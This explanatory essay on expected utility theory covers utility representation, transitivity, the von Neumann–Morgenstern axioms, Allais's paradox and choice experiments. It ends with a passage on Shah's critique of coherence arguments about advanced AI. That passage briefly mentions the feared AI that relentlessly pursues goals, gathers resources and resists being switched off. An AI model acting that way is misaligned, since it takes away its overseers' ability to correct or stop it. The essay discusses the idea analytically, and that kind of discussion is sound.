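# Can a utility function represent any preference? Identical options, arrangement and the limits of expected utility theory

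## Preferences, outcomes and what a utility function records

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to depend on what she believes and wants. Its orthodox form, expected utility theory, is a rule for choosing when she is uncertain what her actions will bring about. For each action, she should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products, then choose the action with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli worked with a version of the rule in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in 1944. Because the values are the agent's own, people often describe the theory as leaving her free to want anything, as long as her wants are consistent.

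Suppose two cups on a table are identical except for their position, and someone always wants the left one. On the usual statement of expected utility theory, she breaks no rule of rational choice, provided that getting the left cup and getting the right cup count as different outcomes. We need the theory's basic terms to see why this condition matters.

### Options, outcomes and preferences

An *option* is something an agent can choose, here taking the left cup or taking the right one. An *outcome* is what results from a choice, described in every respect that the theory takes into account. This usually requires more detail than everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone packing for an outing who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet but not both. An outcome for her should be described as something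 like "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than "I have a bathing suit", because the suit is worth more to her at the beach than at the tennis courts. According to Buchak's *Decision Theory*, Leonard Savage, who built one of the standard versions of the theory in 1954, took an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. The *domain* is the set of outcomes that the agent has preferences over.

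An agent *strictly prefers* one thing to another when she ranks it higher, and she is *indifferent* between them when she ranks them equally. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, while some economists identify it with choice itself. On either view, the meaning of the words rules out strictly preferring both A to B and B to A. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out, that nobody strictly prefers a thing to itself. If the domain held only the outcome "she gets a cup of this kind", both options would lead to it, so a strict preference for the left cup would be a preference for an outcome over itself.

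Indifference also differs from being unable to compare two options. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane is an electrician who has never given much thought to becoming a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career to the other, but she is not indifferent between them either. She would rather be a singer with a $100 bonus than a singer without one, so if she were indifferent between the two careers, she would prefer singing with the bonus to being an astronaut. She does not, because she has no ranking of the two careers.

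### Expected utility, with numbers

Real options seldom lead to one outcome for sure. A *lottery* is a prospect that yields given outcomes with given probabilities, and a *utility function* is an assignment of real numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L that yields outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

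EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ).

Take a walker who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She likes best to stay dry with her hands free, she likes least to get wet, and being dry but encumbered comes in between. Suppose her utilities are these:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

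Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If we change the numbers to 2 for wet, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 8 for dry and free, their order stays the same. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The advice depends on where the middle outcome lies between the worst and the best, as well as on the order. Leaving the umbrella is in effect a lottery with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. In the first set of numbers, being dry but encumbered lies halfway from worst to best, so the walker should leave the umbrella only if the chance of the best outcome is above one half. In the second set it lies a third of the way up, so any chance above one third is enough. The advice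 changes because 0.4 lies between these thresholds. The two sets of numbers therefore describe people with different preferences about gambles, although both rank the three outcomes the same way.

Measurement theorists call a scale *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers is meaningful. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz scores 8 and talc 1, which means that topaz scratches talc, but the scores don't measure how much harder it is. An *interval* scale also fixes the relative size of gaps, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature, but its zero and unit are conventional. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, but the ratio of one temperature difference to another is the same on both scales. Expected utility theory measures utility on an interval scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities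 by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change her ranking of lotteries. For an agent who never faced any risk, an ordinal scale would be enough.

### The preferences come first

An older tradition, that of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, understood utility as pleasure or happiness. On this view, the walker's 5 and 10 would measure how much pleasure or happiness each outcome brings, and a person has reason to prefer the outcome that brings more.

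Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the ordinalists, attacked the idea of such a quantity. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their argument with drinks. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns only the order of your utilities. She can write 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8, and your choices fit both lists equally well. If only the order is real, averaging the numbers makes no sense, and neither does expected utility theory, which depends on those averages.

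Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern rediscovered the solution in a simpler form. They looked at choices between lotteries as well as choices between sure things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. These numbers are arbitrary, like those given to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chances until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has probability 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility must also be 3/4. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility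 would have been 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The method can look circular, since it assumes the rule that the ordinalists had called meaningless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the method runs the rule backwards, from preferences to utilities, much as we infer any hidden quantity from its known relation to something we can observe. The method can fail if, for example, someone ranks Bangkok between the other two cities but likes no lottery between them exactly as much as Bangkok, because then we can't assign Bangkok a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which conditions (the *axioms*) a person's preferences must meet for the method to succeed. When it succeeds, her utility function *represents* her preferences, meaning that the expected utilities order all her lotteries exactly as she does.

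The same procedure works on the cups. If the left cup and the right cup were the only outcomes, any two numbers with the larger on the left would represent the woman's preference, and the size of the gap would mean nothing. To find how strongly she prefers the left cup, we need a third outcome, such as going without a drink. Suppose she is indifferent between the right cup for certain and a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of the left cup and a 1 per cent chance of no drink. If no drink has utility 0 and the left cup has utility 1, the right cup has utility 0.99. Her preference for the left cup is strict but slight, because she would risk going without a drink to get it only if the risk were below 1 per cent.

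On the modern understanding, "the left cup has higher utility for her" means that she prefers the left cup. Its higher utility therefore cannot be her reason for preferring it, because that would only restate the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that expected utility theory cannot describe an agent's reasons for her preferences at all.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this order of derivation, from preferences to utilities, the orthodox view. He contrasts it with a "naive" view, perhaps dominant from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, on which utilities and probabilities come first and preferences ought to follow them. He notes an odd consequence of the orthodox view. If having a utility function just is having preferences that line up with its expected values, nobody can have one and fail to maximise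 its expectation. If an agent's preferences don't match the calculated expected values, the calculation used numbers that were not hers. Easwaran prefers to start from utility and probability and derive what an agent should prefer, though he does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view. Buchak separates two disputes. The first is over whether preferences define utility or only help us discover it. The second, among those who say preferences define it, is over whether the resulting number is only a bookkeeping device or something psychologically real, such as strength of desire. The discussion below uses the orthodox derivation because the claim that a utility function can represent any preference belongs to it.

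A person imagines possible futures in her own head, but she can rank them by any feature they have, including how many people are alive in them or how many of those people have ice cream. The older reading survives in the argument that, because she decides on the basis of what is in her mind, she seems able to weigh only her own anticipated experiences, so a preference for anything else must be a preference for satisfaction in disguise. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, pointed out that this argument confuses the mind that does the calculating with the future mind that the calculation may or may not be about. A commenter on his post gave the example of a dying friend. You can give him a pill that cures him but leaves you convinced that he died, or take a pill yourself that lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well. Anyone who would choose the cure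 is ranking the outcomes by something besides her own later state of mind.

So the woman doesn't have to expect the left cup to please her more, or think it is a better cup. Some philosophers do tie utility to goodness. John Broome, for example, interprets the numbers as a measure of which outcomes are objectively better, but the mathematics stays the same.

### Content, structure and description

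"Can she want that?" runs together three questions.

One question, about content, is whether the theory forbids wanting certain things, such as the left of two identical cups. Another, about structure, is whether a person's wants fit together. Buchak compares this with belief. A man can believe something absurd and still be perfectly consistent, so we can criticise the absurdity without faulting his logic. Logic tests whether his beliefs cohere, and the axioms of decision theory are meant to test preferences in the same way. A person who preferred the left cup to the middle one, the middle one to the right one, and the right one to the left one would have a structural problem, even if each preference were harmless on its own.

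Before answering either question, we need to know who decides whether two options count as the same outcome. If the agent decides, any difference she cares about, including left and right, goes into the outcomes. It is then hard to find a preference that breaks the axioms, because a finer description may always make it consistent with them, and the theory risks ruling out nothing. If the theorist decides, she can refuse to distinguish the cups, and the preference for the left one becomes a preference for an outcome over itself. She has then ruled out that preference without stating a rule about what agents may prefer. So saying that agents may prefer anything tells us little until we settle who describes the outcomes.

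The permissive answer goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues against the view that every rational creature should govern its actions by reason and subdue any passion that competes with it. The section contains his most quoted remark on the subject, that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger does not go against reason. Later in the *Treatise*, he writes that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood, and that truth is agreement with the relations of ideas or with matters of fact. He argues that a passion or a volition does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false, and therefore can neither conflict with reason nor conform to it. On this view, a desire for the left cup cannot be a mistake.

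Philosophers still dispute the argument, and even if it succeeds, it establishes less than decision theorists usually want. Hume did allow criticism of a person who chooses means insufficient for her ends, and Buchak describes expected utility theory as a precise version of that criticism for cases where the agent is unsure what her means will achieve. But he also described the passions as "implying no reference to other passions, volitions, and actions". If each want is complete in itself, it is not obvious why a person's wants should have to form an order, let alone one that numbers can represent. That requirement needs a separate argument, and the best known is that a person whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little for each exchange she favours and end up with what she started with, minus the money.

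## Which patterns of preference a utility function can represent

No utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle, whether or not anyone exploits them. If a woman prefers the left cup to the middle cup, the middle cup to the right cup, and the right cup to the left cup, each cup must have a higher utility than the one she likes less, so the left cup's utility would have to be greater than itself.

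This argument depends on the list of outcomes staying fixed. The left cup has to be the same outcome when she compares it with the middle cup as when she compares it with the right one. If we hold the list fixed, we can say exactly which preferences have a utility function.

### Finite and countable lists

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It is *transitive* if, whenever she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. For a finite list of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

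In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) build a utility function from a finite list of outcomes. They assign 1 to the outcomes a person likes least, 2 to those she likes least among the rest, and so on until every outcome has a number. Each step is possible because some remaining outcome is always liked least. If every remaining outcome had another below it, we could keep moving down until we returned to an outcome we had already passed, and the ranking would contain a circle.

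Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A woman wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The right-hand seat in the front row has a utility of 1, and the left-hand seat in the back row has a utility of 2,000. If we count rows from the screen and columns from the left, the seat in row r and column c has a utility of 50r − c + 1. She prefers the left because the exit is on that side, but the formula doesn't depend on that reason. For someone who preferred the right within each row for no reason, the formula would be 50r + c − 50.

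That method starts from the lowest-ranked outcome, and an infinite list may not have one. Another construction works if the list is *countable*, meaning that we can number its members first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, takes the outcomes one at a time, in any order, treating outcomes between which the agent is indifferent as one. The first outcome gets 0. If the seventh, for example, ranks above all the earlier ones, it gets 7, and if it ranks below them all, it gets −7. Otherwise, it gets a fraction between the numbers of the nearest ones above and below it. There is always such a fraction, however close together the two numbers are, so we never have to go back and change a number. Any two outcomes both get their numbers after finitely many steps, and those numbers are in the right order.

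### Circles, gaps and ties

A utility function can't represent incomplete preferences either, but for a different reason than with circular ones. Jane, the electrician, has no preference between being a singer and being an astronaut, but she isn't indifferent between them. If a utility function assigns the two careers equal numbers, it represents her as indifferent, and if it assigns them unequal numbers, it represents her as preferring one.

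Fishburn proves that if strict preference is transitive but leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, we can still number a countable list of outcomes so that a preferred outcome always has the higher number. However, a higher number doesn't always mean that an outcome is preferred. For Jane, we might assign 1 to singing, 2 to singing with a bonus and 1.5 to being an astronaut, even though she has no preference between singing and being an astronaut.

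It is also less clear that Jane has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that rationality governs the judgements a person has but doesn't require her to have one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in her preferences could be filled without breaking the other rules, which is a weaker condition than completeness.

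Sensible-looking ways of deciding can produce both gaps and circles. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a parent who ranks one thing above another only when all her children agree, so she has a gap wherever two of them disagree. They also describe a person who uses three criteria and goes with the majority. Suppose she ranks three flats A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on light, and C, A, B on quiet. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two criteria out of three. The majority preferences form a circle even though each criterion gives a consistent order.

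Transitivity also applies to ties. Fishburn imagines someone who likes her coffee black and can't taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes. She is indifferent between no grains and one, between one and two, and so on, but she prefers no grains to a thousand. A utility function would have to give the same number to both cups in each neighbouring pair, and hence to every cup in the series. One remedy is to say that she prefers one cup to another only when their numbers differ by more than some fixed amount. That describes her well, but a higher number then no longer always means a preferred outcome.

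### How much an ordering rules out

We can see how restrictive transitivity is by counting the patterns of preference it allows. A list of n outcomes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If an agent has to choose a winner in every pair, with no ties, she can answer in 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 ways. Only n! of these sets of answers are transitive, one for each ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Ways to answer | Transitive | Share |
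|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

So the requirement is mild for three cups and extremely demanding for ten. The share doesn't measure how often people break it, because people don't answer such questions at random. The requirement doesn't favour any outcome over another. With three cups, it excludes only the two circles, one in each direction, and each cup comes first in two of the remaining six sets of answers. The agent can hold any single preference, but she can't combine her preferences however she likes.

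### When there are too many outcomes

Some complete and transitive rankings still have no utility function. This can happen only when the set of options is *uncountable*, meaning too large to number first, second, third and so on. The real numbers are the standard example of an uncountable set. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that any list of them leaves some out.

A condition named after the economist Gérard Debreu, who worked on this problem in 1954, requires the outcomes to have a countable subset such that, whenever the agent prefers x to y and neither belongs to the subset, some member of the subset ranks strictly between them. (Again, outcomes between which she is indifferent count as one.) Fishburn proves that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it meets this condition, though he concedes that the condition has no simple, intuitive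 interpretation. Roughly, the countable subset works like the marks on a ruler. We can assign numbers to the marks by the method for countable lists, and then place every other outcome by the marks above and below it. The preferences of someone who simply wants more money meet the condition, because there is a fractional amount between any two amounts.

Suppose that each outcome is a sum of money, which can be any real number, together with a cup. A woman always prefers more money and, if the sums are equal, prefers the left cup. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short proof that no utility function can represent such preferences.

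Suppose she had one, u. For every amount a, she prefers a with the left cup to a with the right cup, so

u(a, left) > u(a, right).

There is therefore a gap on the number line between these two utilities. If b is a larger amount than a, she prefers b even with the right cup, so

u(b, right) > u(a, left).

The gap for b therefore lies wholly above the gap for a, so no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), because there is one between any two different real numbers. Picking one from each gap gives a different rational number for every real amount of money. But the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers are not, so there are too few rational numbers for this, and u cannot exist.

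The ranking fails Debreu's condition. Nothing ranks between "a with the left cup" and "a with the right cup", so the countable subset would have to include at least one of the two for every amount a, which would make it uncountable.

A utility function can represent a preference for the left cup. If the woman valued the left cup at one cent, u could be the amount in dollars plus 0.01 for the left cup. A utility function also exists if she puts the side first and uses money only to break ties. For amounts a of zero or more, a/(1 + a) rises with a but never reaches 1, so u can be a/(1 + a) for the right cup and 1 + a/(1 + a) for the left. But no utility function can represent her preferences over these outcomes if she prefers the left cup when the amounts are equal and would give up no money for it. She then has a strict preference for the left cup at each of uncountably many amounts, and any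 increase in money outweighs it.

A more familiar condition, continuity, rules this out. Preferences are *continuous* if a strict preference never reverses when we change the two outcomes by a small enough amount. Dean explains that Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function on a wide class of sets, including the usual spaces of quantities of goods. The money-first woman's preferences are not continuous, because she prefers the left cup when the sums are equal but switches if any money, however little, is added to the right cup.

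The difficulty disappears if money comes in whole cents, as real money does, because the outcomes are then countable. We can give n cents with the right cup the utility n and n cents with the left cup the utility n + 0.5. But these utilities are only guaranteed to represent her choices between certain outcomes.

### Four axioms for risk

If the domain consists of lotteries, a utility function of the ordinary kind may order them correctly and still not represent the agent as maximising expected utility. For that, the number of each lottery has to be its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this is possible exactly when her preferences meet four axioms:

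1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Continuity*: if she likes C at least as much as B and B at least as much as A, there is a probability p such that she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A with probability 1 − p.
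4. *Independence*: take any lottery C and any probability p above zero. She likes A at least as much as B exactly when she likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries. Continuity here concerns small changes in probability, whereas in Debreu's theorem it concerns small changes in the outcomes. A further background assumption is that she cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, not the number of stages in the lottery. The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* points out that this is a substantial assumption, although textbooks usually build it into the definitions.

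By the theorem, her preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet the axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes whose expected values order the lotteries as she does. This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

The function comes from the method that gave Bangkok its utility, with the best and worst outcomes as the ends of the scale. (If she is indifferent between all outcomes, give them all the same number.) Dean, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, proves the two facts we need. Independence implies that, of two lotteries between the best and the worst outcome, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. Together with continuity, it implies that for each outcome there is exactly one such lottery that she likes just as much. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. Now take any lottery and replace each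 of its outcomes by the matching lottery between best and worst. By independence, she is indifferent to the replacement. After it, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best is

p₁·u(o₁) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ),

which is the expected utility of the lottery she started with. She prefers higher chances of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The other direction is easier. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order never cycles, which gives completeness and transitivity. Any number between two others is a weighted average of them, which gives continuity. Independence holds because when two lotteries share a component C with the same probability, C adds the same amount to both expected utilities and so can't affect which is larger.

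So we can assign any numbers we like to a finite list of outcomes and get preferences that meet all four axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes an agent likes, or how much she likes one compared with another. But once assigned, those numbers determine her ranking of every lottery. The woman who gives 0 to no drink, 0.99 to the right cup and 1 to the left cup must prefer the right cup for certain to a 98 per cent chance of the left one. She must also prefer a 50 per cent chance of the right cup to a 49 per cent chance of the left, because 0.495 is more than 0.49. If she had the first preference but reversed the second, she would break independence, although each of her preferences would be unobjectionable by itself.

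When the money-first woman's money comes in whole cents, continuity is the axiom she violates. She ranks three outcomes from worst to best: 10 cents with the right cup, 10 cents with the left cup, and 11 cents with the right cup. If their utilities were 10, 10.5 and 11, she would be indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two. If the left cup added a millionth instead of a half, she would give it up for any chance of the extra cent above one in a million. But suppose she would give it up for *any* chance of the extra cent, however small. Then she prefers every lottery with some chance of 11 cents to the middle outcome, and with no chance of it she just gets the worst outcome, so there is no probability at which she is indifferent. To represent this preference, the bonus for the left cup would have to be positive but smaller than every positive fraction of the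 value of a cent, and no real number is that small.

Is it irrational to have such preferences? The usual objection to continuity is that no probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who say this will cross a street to pick up a $10 note. This shows that most people trade small risks of death for small gains, but not that rationality requires them to. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, despite its title, doesn't treat continuity as a requirement of coherence either. It defends the axiom on the grounds that adopting it makes no practical difference. If an agent violates only this axiom, their preferences can still be represented in a more complicated way. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a representation that uses a list of expected utilities instead of a single number, and compares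 lists the way a dictionary orders words. For the money-first woman, the first entry would be the expected number of cents and the second would be the probability of the left cup.

Independence is more controversial. *Why you must maximize expected utility* illustrates its appeal with a bet that might be called off. You can bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that the organiser will cancel the game and send you a book instead. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and your choice makes no difference if it is cancelled, so you should bet on heads whatever you think of the book.

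The same essay discusses a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A parent has one old car and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to the elder and giving it to the younger, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. If the only outcomes are "the elder gets it" and "the younger gets it", no choice of utilities can give the coin toss a higher expected utility than both outcomes. For example, if both have utility 5, the toss has expected utility 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.

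### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, present it with his original prizes, in millions of francs:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 100 for certain | 100 with probability 0.11, nothing with 0.89 |
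| Riskier option | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with 0.89, nothing with 0.01 | 500 with probability 0.10, nothing with 0.90 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, and many people agree. Suppose that a utility function u over amounts of money represented these preferences. The first one requires

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0).

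Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Adding 0.89·u(0) to both sides turns the left side into the expected utility of the safer option in the second choice, and the right side into that of the riskier one. So the safer option has to be better in the second choice too. This holds whatever the values of u(0), u(100) and u(500), so it doesn't help to suppose that the agent is very cautious, or that she has little use for more than 100 million.

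We can also see how the choices break independence. Let G be a gamble that gives 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. In the first choice, both options give 100 with probability 0.89. With the remaining probability of 0.11, the safer option gives 100 and the riskier one gives G. The second choice is the same except that both options give nothing, instead of 100, with probability 0.89. According to independence, the part the two options share shouldn't matter, so a person should take the safer option both times if they prefer 100 to G, and the riskier one both times if they prefer G.

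Allais gave two reasons for thinking that the shared part matters. The first is that certainty has a value of its own when the sure prize is so large. In the second choice nothing is certain, and the chances of ending up with nothing are almost the same (89 and 90 per cent), so it makes sense to go for the bigger prize. The second reason, which Baccelli and Mongin think goes deeper, is that the same 1 per cent chance of nothing matters to a different degree depending on the rest of the lottery. In the first choice it is the only chance of nothing, whereas in the second it is added to an 89 per cent chance of nothing. This directly denies independence, since it makes the value of one part of a lottery depend on the other parts.

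Allais's preferences are complete and contain no cycles, so we could rank his four lotteries and number them 1 to 4. But no utility function over sums of money has expected values that give that order. Baccelli and Mongin, following Mongin's earlier work, read the example as an argument about what it is rational to prefer as well as a prediction of what people do. Some philosophers respond by counting "nothing, when I could have had 100 for certain" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", but that changes the list of outcomes.

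### Whether people's choices fit

Experimenters can hold the list fixed by treating sums of money as the only outcomes. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, did so with 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn. They used seven lotteries, each with three possible prizes between nothing and 24 pounds or euros, and arranged them in 15 menus: nine pairs, four sets of three and two sets of four. Each person saw every menu five times, making 75 decisions without learning any results in between. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and played out the chosen lottery for real money. Participants could decline to choose, but if the experimenters drew that decision, they had to choose after all and pay a fee of 0.50.

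Dohmen and Gerasimou's design included a test of independence much less dramatic than Allais's. One menu contained two lotteries, each with an expected value of 12. The first gave 10 with probability 0.30 and 20 with probability 0.45, and the second gave 9 with probability 0.40 and 24 with probability 0.35. In another menu, they halved all these probabilities and assigned the remaining probability to winning nothing. Someone who obeys independence will choose the corresponding lottery in both menus.

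People who see the same menu five times often choose differently. Dohmen and Gerasimou first treated this as indifference and merged each person's five answers to each menu. On this reading, 80 people (26 per cent) fitted a single complete and transitive ranking across all 75 decisions, and 53 (17 per cent) also fitted expected utility. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because simulated participants who chose at random were almost always at least two choices away from any consistent ranking, even in a single round of 15. However, some of the 80 may have had changing preferences rather than being indifferent, since 65 of them also met the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou used to identify people whose preferences might vary randomly from one occasion to the next.

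They then took each round of 15 menus separately and allowed no ties. The first and last rounds presented the menus in the same order, which makes them directly comparable:

| Share of participants who | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| fitted a strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| fitted expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| broke transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| broke independence | 32% | 25% |
| declined at least one menu | 16% | 15% |

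People became more consistent by answering the same questions again. They also became faster, taking an average of 20.7 seconds per decision in the first round and 8.1 in the last. When participants had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and last rounds, the experimenters asked them which lottery they now preferred. About 71 per cent of the answers favoured the later choice. This suggests that many of the early inconsistencies were mistakes, or came from people who had not yet worked out what they wanted.

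The merged answers show a similar pattern for circles. About half the participants broke transitivity somewhere, but none had a settled circle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Breaches of independence were more persistent, and their decline was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06). This doesn't show that independence is harder to obey than transitivity, because only one pair of menus tested independence, while five sets of three lotteries tested transitivity.

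The refusal rate hardly changed. Of the 486 refusals in the experiment, 192 came from the menu with the halved probabilities, and 20 people refused it all five times. They may have had a real gap in their preferences, like Jane's. But this menu also had the smallest expected winnings and the most awkward probabilities, such as 0.225, so they may have thought the comparison wasn't worth the effort.

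Choices without explicit risk can be inconsistent too. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire about nine holiday packages, which differed in city, hotel, food and price. It asked respondents to compare all 36 pairs and allowed "equally desirable" as an answer. Only 15 per cent of about 1,300 responses were fully transitive, though most of the others were far from random. The nine packages form 84 sets of three, and the median response broke transitivity in six of them. Someone who picked each of the three answers with equal probability would break it in about 44.

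A quarter of the respondents violated transitivity on one set of three packages. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the same hotel rating, food rating and price listed in a different order. Almost everyone called these two equally desirable, but many people ranked them differently against the third, a slightly cheaper weekend with better food and a slightly worse hotel. Osborne and Rubinstein counted the two descriptions as separate alternatives, so this combination of answers violated transitivity.

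## The argument that every behaviour maximises some utility function

Osborne and Rubinstein could find circles in people's holiday choices because they had fixed the alternatives beforehand. Suppose instead that we count only complete histories as outcomes, where a *history* is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. Then every behaviour maximises some utility function, however pointless it looks.

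Rohin Shah used this fact in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) to criticise a common way of reasoning about advanced AI. This reasoning starts from *coherence arguments*, according to which anyone who departs from expected utility theory will sometimes do worse by her own standards than she could have. A very intelligent machine would presumably notice and correct such failures, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people find that alarming because they imagine a machine that pursues some goal relentlessly, gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off.

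Shah objects that coherence arguments don't supply the goal. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces the objection to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't imply having goals. Fernandez thinks this argument is sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

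The first premise needs a proof. Shah has no formal definition of "goal-directed", so he supports the second premise with examples, such as a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Few people would say either is trying to achieve anything.

### A utility function for any policy

A *policy* specifies what an agent does after every possible history so far. Shah's utility function gives a point for each action that agrees with it:

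U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy earns a point at every step. No agent can earn more than that, so the policy maximises the total.

Take a machine with two buttons, left (L) and right (R), which an agent presses three times. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete histories. A policy has to settle the first press, the second press after each of two beginnings, and the third press after each of four, which makes seven decisions. So there are 2 to the power 7, or 128, policies that leave nothing to chance. Here is one with no pattern to it, such as seven coin tosses might produce:

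| Pressed so far | nothing | L | R | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next press | L | L | R | R | L | L | L |

An agent with this policy presses left, left, right. If we go through each history and count the presses that agree with the policy, we get its utility:

| History | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

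The agent's own history ranks highest, with no ties. We would have got the same kind of result starting from any of the other 127 policies.

Sixteen of the 128 policies, including the original, tie for the top score of 3. They all press left, left, right and differ only in what they would do after beginnings that never occur. The tie breaks if the machine occasionally registers the wrong button, because every beginning then has some chance of occurring. A policy that disagrees with the original anywhere loses expected points there and can't make them up elsewhere, so the original is the only policy with the highest expected utility.

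The counting also needs a small change if the agent's actions can end the game early. Suppose the policy's first press switches the machine off. The policy then scores 1, whereas an agent that presses the other button first and follows the policy for the next two steps scores 2. One remedy is to award no further points after the first departure from the policy. The second agent then scores 0, so the original policy again scores highest.

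Shah points out that others had given the construction before him. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used a version of it to show that some reward function would make an AI system behave as its user intends. Let H be the set of histories in which it does so, and reward the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. As long as H isn't empty, the best policy under this reward stays within H. Leike and colleagues call the example trivial and go on to ask whether anyone could learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data. Writing the function down would require already knowing which histories belong to H.

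The same is true of Shah's function. We need the complete policy before we can write U, so U contains no information about the agent's behaviour that we didn't put into it. One commenter on his post compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

### Constant utility

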